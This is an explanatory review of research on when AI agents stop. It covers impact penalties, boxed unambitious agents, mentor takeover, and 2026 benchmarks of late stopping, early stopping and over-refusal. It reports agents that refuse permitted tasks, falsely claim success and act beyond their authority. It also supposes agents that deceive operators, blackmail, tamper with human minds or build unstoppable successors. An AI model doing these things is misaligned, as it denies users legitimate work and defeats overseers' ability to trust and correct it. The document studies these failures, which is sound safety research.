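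An agent can also reduce its measured impact in unwelcome ways. Yudkowsky worries that it might freeze everything within reach, alter people's brains so that they don't notice its work, or cancel out the good it has done. For example, a robot might fill the tank by one o'clock and empty it five minutes later, because that leaves the world closer to how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

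Choosing μ is also difficult. If it is large enough, the AI does nothing. Similarly, *RLVP* (2026) found that success fell to zero in every run when agents were trained with a penalty for breaking rules but no reward for finishing. A designer might start with a large μ and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might stay idle through a million reductions and then become dangerous at the next one. There may be no safe value in between, since news that the AI had done anything at all could affect politics and research.

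Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the effects we want from limits on an AI's impact. For example, two AIs could help aim a laser at an asteroid, one calculating the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case the laser will miss and its own answer will have little impact. Together, the two answers let the laser deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can tell that the other is on, and they don't claim to have found every such problem.

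### Should impact be a constraint instead?

A designer could forbid any impact above 0.1 instead of penalizing it. Under the penalty with μ at 10, the agent never goes above 0.1 either, but it also has a reason to reduce an impact of 0.01 to 0.001, which might lead it to freeze things or empty the tank. A constraint removes that reason, though it lets the agent cause any impact up to 0.1. If even doing nothing has a measured impact above 0.1, perhaps because the baseline is poor, no plan satisfies the constraint, while the penalty still ranks the plans.

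Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses penalties large enough to act as constraints. His agent has five separate scores, for deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task score is bounded and has the smallest weight. If it runs from −1 to 1, and the mildest effect that matters lowers the score for irreversible effects by 0.1, that score needs more than 20 times the task's weight to outweigh any gain on the task. If the mildest effect lowers it by only 0.001, it needs more than 2,000 times the task's weight, and no finite weight can rule out every effect, however small.

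### An agent with nothing to gain outside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove the agent's reason for seeking power instead of penalizing power-seeking. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent and the operator exchange text, and the operator gives rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

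The agent maximizes reward only for the current episode. Without the room, it might use the episode to take control of its rewards from outside. If it also sought rewards beyond the current episode, it might persuade the operator to go out and do something that would raise them. With both the room and the episode limit, it can affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it is trying to get.

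The agent still has to learn this. It might model its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this model as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models that need little working memory during an episode. A model that tracks events outside the room as well as inside it should need more.

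They prove that, in the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. They also prove that as the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on models that give it no outside ambitions approaches one. Both results assume that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and the first also assumes that the agent considers the mentor's true way of choosing. The second also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that gives the agent outside ambitions uses more memory than the true model. As indirect support, they note that successful game-playing programs tended to use more memory in larger environments.

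The guarantee covers only the long run, and Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument that the agent would be safe before then. They also call the algorithm "wildly intractable", since it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The agent's lack of ambition doesn't make its answers correct. It earns reward for convincing the operator, so it might design a pump that looks sound but floods the building. Cohen and colleagues think operators could catch such mistakes by asking the agent in a later episode to argue against its own proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, but note that an operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing once outside.

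Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address harms that nobody has listed. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers it possible to receive −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability q to getting −L from now on, the value it expects is at most

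1 − (L + 1)q

A trusted mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or less. If L is 999, a probability of one in 500 is enough for the mentor to take over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own optimizing will never be the first to cause an event that a K-bit program can recognize from the agent's record. The designer doesn't have to think of the event, but the mentors must avoid causing it, and each extra bit in its description doubles the L required. The proof relies on "stopping complexity", which measures how easily a short program can pick out the present moment as new. Despite its name, this quantity has nothing to do with whether the agent stops, and the theorem sets no end to the agent's work. The theorem is relevant to stopping because a mentor who takes over can shut the agent down. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge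 that by then the agent may have built a successor that the mentor can't stop. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones.

### What a finite horizon makes easier to check

A deadline also helps anyone who wants to check an agent in advance. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his safety conditions. For example, a robot might run another program and flood the kitchen if that program ever finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such a robot was safe could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

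If the check covers only a fixed number of steps, the robot passes as long as it doesn't flood the kitchen within them, so a check of a hundred steps will miss a valve that opens on the hundred and first. Nayebi argues that a randomized procedure can decide the question for a fixed number of steps in a reasonable time, provided that the number isn't too large. However, his definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, and test runs alone can't show that. A thousand runs without a violation are good evidence only that the probability is below about 0.3 per cent.

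Nayebi also considers agents that create other agents. His guarantee requires each new agent to inherit the same safety scores, because otherwise a robot could pass its own check and create a helper that does the damage.

### A short task doesn't mean a small mind

A limit on an agent's goals may do little to limit what it knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order. They prove that if the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices contain a predictive model of its environment. Someone who can question the agent about enough goals can recover the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

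√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a jug lands 90 per cent of its pours and an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals with five steps, we can estimate the jug's reliability from the agent's choices to within about 0.22. If the agent can handle goals with fifty steps, we can estimate it to within 0.064. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some of them.

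The theorem applies to agents that are competent at a varied set of goals, in an environment where every state can be reached from every other. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that can only fill one tank, or an environment with a fixed supply of pours. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model of its environment. But a general assistant that can carry out any moderately long task needs knowledge that would also serve for longer plans, and it keeps that knowledge even if it is given only short tasks.

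### Are bounded tasks still safer?

A robot with four pours and no way to get more can put at most twelve litres of water on the floor by pouring, however badly its designer wrote the goal. This protection comes from the limit on its means. The target adds to it, because the robot has no reason to keep pouring once the tank is full. An unbounded goal provides neither a limit on means nor a point at which to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also supports limiting an agent's abilities, since it proves that a sufficiently constrained agent can improve on the present state even with an imperfect goal.

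In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz makes a broader case for systems that have large effects only within a chosen domain and that people can interrupt. For example, a laboratory assistant could search for drugs and test them on cells, with an outside check before each experiment. It would need to understand chemistry but not how to persuade people or copy itself to another computer. The article compares this with Eric Drexler's idea of AI services, each of which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time.

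This argument rests partly on the uneven abilities of AI models in early 2025, when one model could answer doctorate-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. Mateusz acknowledges that this unevenness might not last. The approach also works only where people understand the domain well enough to set the bounds, so the article rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though perhaps not some of its subtasks.

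Owners may not want the bounds either. An agent that acts by itself is often more useful than one that waits for approval, so people have a reason to loosen the rules or follow them only technically. One commenter on Mateusz's article doubts that a useful bounded system would stop others from building more powerful ones. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI that keeps to cautious interpretations of its goal is at a significant disadvantage against one that doesn't. He would rather the AI learn which side effects people would reject, so that it could avoid those and still use the rest of its abilities.

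## What do current AI agents do when a task is finished?

Most AI agents today are language models running in a loop. The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then replies with either an action, such as running a command, or a final answer. An ordinary program called a harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer or uses a tool with a name like "done". Otherwise it goes on until it hits a limit on turns, time or money, if the developer has set one.

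Neither kind of ending depends on whether the agent has reached its target. Suppose a language model controls the robot that fills the ten-litre tank. The model can send the message "done" at any water level. It might do so at six litres, or it might reach nine litres and keep reading the gauge. A limit of twenty turns bounds the robot's effort, as the four pours do, but it ends the run at whatever level the tank has reached.

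### Loops without a working limit

Common frameworks for building agents let developers cap the number of turns. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and they confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

One of these projects asked a model for a plan, and asked again whenever the program couldn't read the reply or rejected the plan. When the model gave an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. Such loops end if the model gives a usable reply, but it may never give one. A limit also has to cover any outer loop that restarts the work. If an agent may take only ten turns per attempt, but a second agent can keep sending its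 work back, the total number of turns has no limit.

The 47 projects make up about 0.7 per cent of the sample, but this isn't the rate at which agents run forever, because Hou and colleagues examined code and didn't measure how often the loops failed to stop in use. They also left out agents that make no progress for reasons that can't be seen in the code.

Users complain about agents that don't stop. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. In the largest category, with 15.4 per cent of the reports, agents kept running without making progress. One user's agent apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Agents stopped before the task was complete in 4.5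 per cent of the reports.

These shares reflect what people choose to post. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the categories. Of the 17 who rated idle running, 11 had experienced it. But across all 23 categories, a failure's share of the Reddit accounts had almost no correlation with the proportion of users who had experienced it. Idle running also includes both agents that had finished and agents that were stuck, so the category doesn't show how often an agent carries on after success.

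### Carrying on after success

Measuring how late an agent stops requires knowing when it first succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) determined this for agents that fix software bugs in *Termination Lag*. They saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests, so the measurement couldn't affect the agents' behavior. If the code first passes at step F and the agent stops at step S, the lag is S − F.

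The table gives medians for a benchmark of 500 tasks from Python projects. The last two columns cover only runs that ended with a correct fix.

| Model | Step of first correct fix | Steps after it | Share of the run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The agents spent about half to two-thirds of the extra steps checking their work, for instance by running tests, and much of the rest looking through the code. Most of these steps did no harm beyond the cost of running them. But in 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed. Laguna-XS.2 was the least steady. On a benchmark covering nine programming languages, it broke and then repaired its fix in 31 per cent of such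 runs, and in another 8 per cent it broke the fix and never repaired it.

The extra steps are wasteful only in hindsight, because an agent that can't see the official tests doesn't know which of its edits is correct. Cim and colleagues also report how often the first edit was already correct. We calculate from those figures that if agents always stopped after the first edit, Qwen3-Coder's success rate on the Python tasks would fall from 44 per cent to about 36, and Laguna-XS.2's on the nine-language benchmark would fall from 48 per cent to about 25. Stopping at the first correct fix would not have lowered the success rate, but an agent would need to recognize that the fix was correct.

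*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines late stopping differently, as a "termination miss" in which the agent gives its final answer and then goes on reasoning or using tools. An agent that tests a correct fix twenty times before submitting it is late by Cim and colleagues' measure but not by this one. The paper's 303 example runs can't be used to estimate how often termination misses happen, because the researchers took successful runs and inserted ten kinds of failure in roughly equal numbers. They used these runs to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the kind of failure in fewer than half of them, even with the best model they tried. Late stopping may therefore be hard to count automatically in ordinary records of agents' runs.

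Some agents reach the goal but never report it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only what was in front of it, received no message that an action had worked, and had to end by reporting the result. The researchers scored the state of the house and the report separately. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B left the house in the right state in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of tasks. When a correct report was also required, their scores fell to 37.1 and 17.4 per cent.

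InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it ran out of steps without reporting. After reaching the goal, it mostly wandered around the house. The ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely made their correct reports an average of one or two steps after meeting the goal. In these short tasks, agents usually either stopped promptly or failed to stop properly, whereas the coding agents typically checked for a while before submitting.

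### Stopping too early

Agents also showed the opposite failure on the same household tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9 per cent of its episodes with a report that didn't match the state of the house, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54 per cent. Depending on the model, 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may have used the report simply to end the episode. Chen and colleagues say their method can't separate these causes.

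Making an agent less hasty doesn't necessarily teach it when to stop. In another test, the agents were told when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and its rate of full success rose by only 0.9 points.

Newer models still falsely claim success, though less often than they admit failure or run out of budget. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control a robot that handles objects, and they can call "done" either because they have finished or because they can't proceed. GPT-6 Astra called it in 72 of 75 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 63 and 54 of 75 under two set-ups. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15 per cent of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 34 and 27 per cent.

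An agent can also stop early without claiming to have finished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a whole research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and explained what would disprove it, but it hadn't written any code for an experiment. It then said it was ready for its next instruction. No further instruction was coming, though pausing there would have been sensible in a conversation. Users seem to mind early stopping less than other failures. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, they rated its seriousness at about 2.4 on a five-point scale.

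Agents also stop short out of caution. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) built 1,000 sets of four related tasks and tested 17 combinations of model and harness. One task in each set looks risky, but the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7 per cent of these permitted tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 40.4 per cent.

Some of those failures are ordinary mistakes. A failure counts as over-refusal only if the agent refuses, stops or avoids a necessary step while some safe action could still lead to completion. This is close to giving up inside the capture basin, since Aubin's regulation map also keeps the actions that leave a safe route to the target. The comparison is an inference, but it defines early stopping precisely. For example, a robot that stops at six litres has stopped too early if it has a pour left, and has simply failed otherwise.

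### Doing more than the user allowed

Each set in *AgentBoundary* also contains a task that looks routine but requires an action the agent has no authority to take. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5 per cent of these, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 82.2 per cent, and an "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B in 66.4 per cent. The Qwen model also completed 90.2 per cent of the risky-looking tasks it was allowed to do, so it seems to have been less cautious overall.

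Caution and usefulness don't have to trade off so directly. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the unauthorized tasks and completed about twice as many of the authorized ones. GPT-5.5 also completed more of the authorized tasks when it ran in a different harness, rising from 28.1 per cent in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, to 36.6 per cent in OpenClaw, a harness that encourages the agent to keep using tools until it has finished. Its safety score was slightly higher in OpenClaw, so encouragement to persist didn't lead to more overreach in this test.

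Yang and colleagues measured whether agents break a constraint while pursuing a goal, not whether they take on extra work after reaching it. Mittal and colleagues' accounts are closer to everyday overreach. In 7.5 per cent of them, the agent acted outside the scope of the task, but we can't estimate from these accounts how common that is either.

### Holding a level

The tank's owner may want the robot to keep the level steady instead of filling the tank once. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised 2026) tested whether language models can do this kind of job. It ran each of two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times in each of four simple environments, with 100 steps per run.

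In one environment, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level near a target by choosing how much to add at each step. It earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded. The next environment had two independent levels of this kind, each with a target of 100. Both models sometimes did well for a while, then drove one level far past its target while managing the other.

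In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units to one level at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with only brief interruptions. At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points and left the level so high that the penalty was nearly 110,000. The run ended with the level 10,978 above its target of 100. The model had seen both the reward and the penalty at every step.

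The runs had no stop action. The models could add zero, but they had to answer at all 100 steps, so the experiment tests holding a level rather than completing a task. Both models are two years old, so the results don't show how current models would behave.

### Why don't they stop?

An agent that keeps working after a task is finished may have failed to detect that it is finished. It may be copying its own earlier steps, or its training may have rewarded persistence. It may also have a goal for which more is always better. These explanations overlap, and most of the studies recorded only behaviour, which often fits several of them.

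*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' judgments of search results separately from their actions. The agents answered questions using a search tool that the researchers could make fail. The researchers asked each agent to judge each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking didn't affect the run. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to answer, doing so on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of the 284 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

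Failure to recognize the situation can't explain this, but a useless search result differs from a finished task. The coding agents might have had real doubts about their fixes, and the wandering household agents might not have noticed that the lamp was on. Asking a separate copy of each agent whether the task was complete would help determine this.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change when the agents stopped. When they told three smaller models that they had eight actions, the models gave most of their answers to questions with a failing tool on the eighth. With sixteen actions, they waited until the sixteenth. Adding a prompt rule to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly at best. The rule worked reliably only when the harness enforced it by removing every action except answering, and success with a failing tool then rose for every model. These results favour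 building the stopping rule into the harness over relying on the model to follow it.

The coding agents' repeated tests look like the over-verification that Bostrom described. However, only 1 to 4 per cent of the successful runs in each of Cim and colleagues' settings reached a limit. The others ended because the agent submitted its work. An agent that maximized its chance of success, and lost nothing by checking, would have kept checking until it ran out of steps. We would expect an agent to submit earlier if it needed only enough confidence, or if it lost something by each check. This counts against the simplest form of the "more is better" explanation, at least for these agents.

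In *BioBlue*, the model can't have been maximizing its total score, because the 325 units it added at step 99 earned 325 points but raised that step's penalty by about 3,250. It might have been maximizing the amount it added and ignoring the penalty, but that doesn't fit another run, in which GPT-4o mini had pushed a level 210 units above its target and then added 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units on successive steps. A model maximizing the amount it added would have had no reason to add less each time, and one trying to return to the target would have added nothing. GPT-4o mini seems to have been continuing a number sequence. In an environment where it harvested a renewable resource, the same model repeatedly took 2, 3 and 4 units while 20 were available.

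Imitation explains these patterns better than maximization does, although it may not explain every run. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that once a model starts to run away, it usually doesn't recover. This could be because each bad action in the record encourages another, or because the model's goal has undergone a lasting change. They also suggest that the models have trouble tracking two goals at once, or that long repetition disturbs their internal activity. The task can be done without the record of past actions, so repeating it without that record would test the imitation hypothesis directly.

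The role of training has the least evidence. Benchmarks commonly give an agent that submits a correct fix at once the same credit as one that checks it for forty more steps. If developers train agents on scores like these, extra checking doesn't lower the agent's score, and it sometimes catches an error. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with a small penalty for each step, and compare how often each stops too late or too early.
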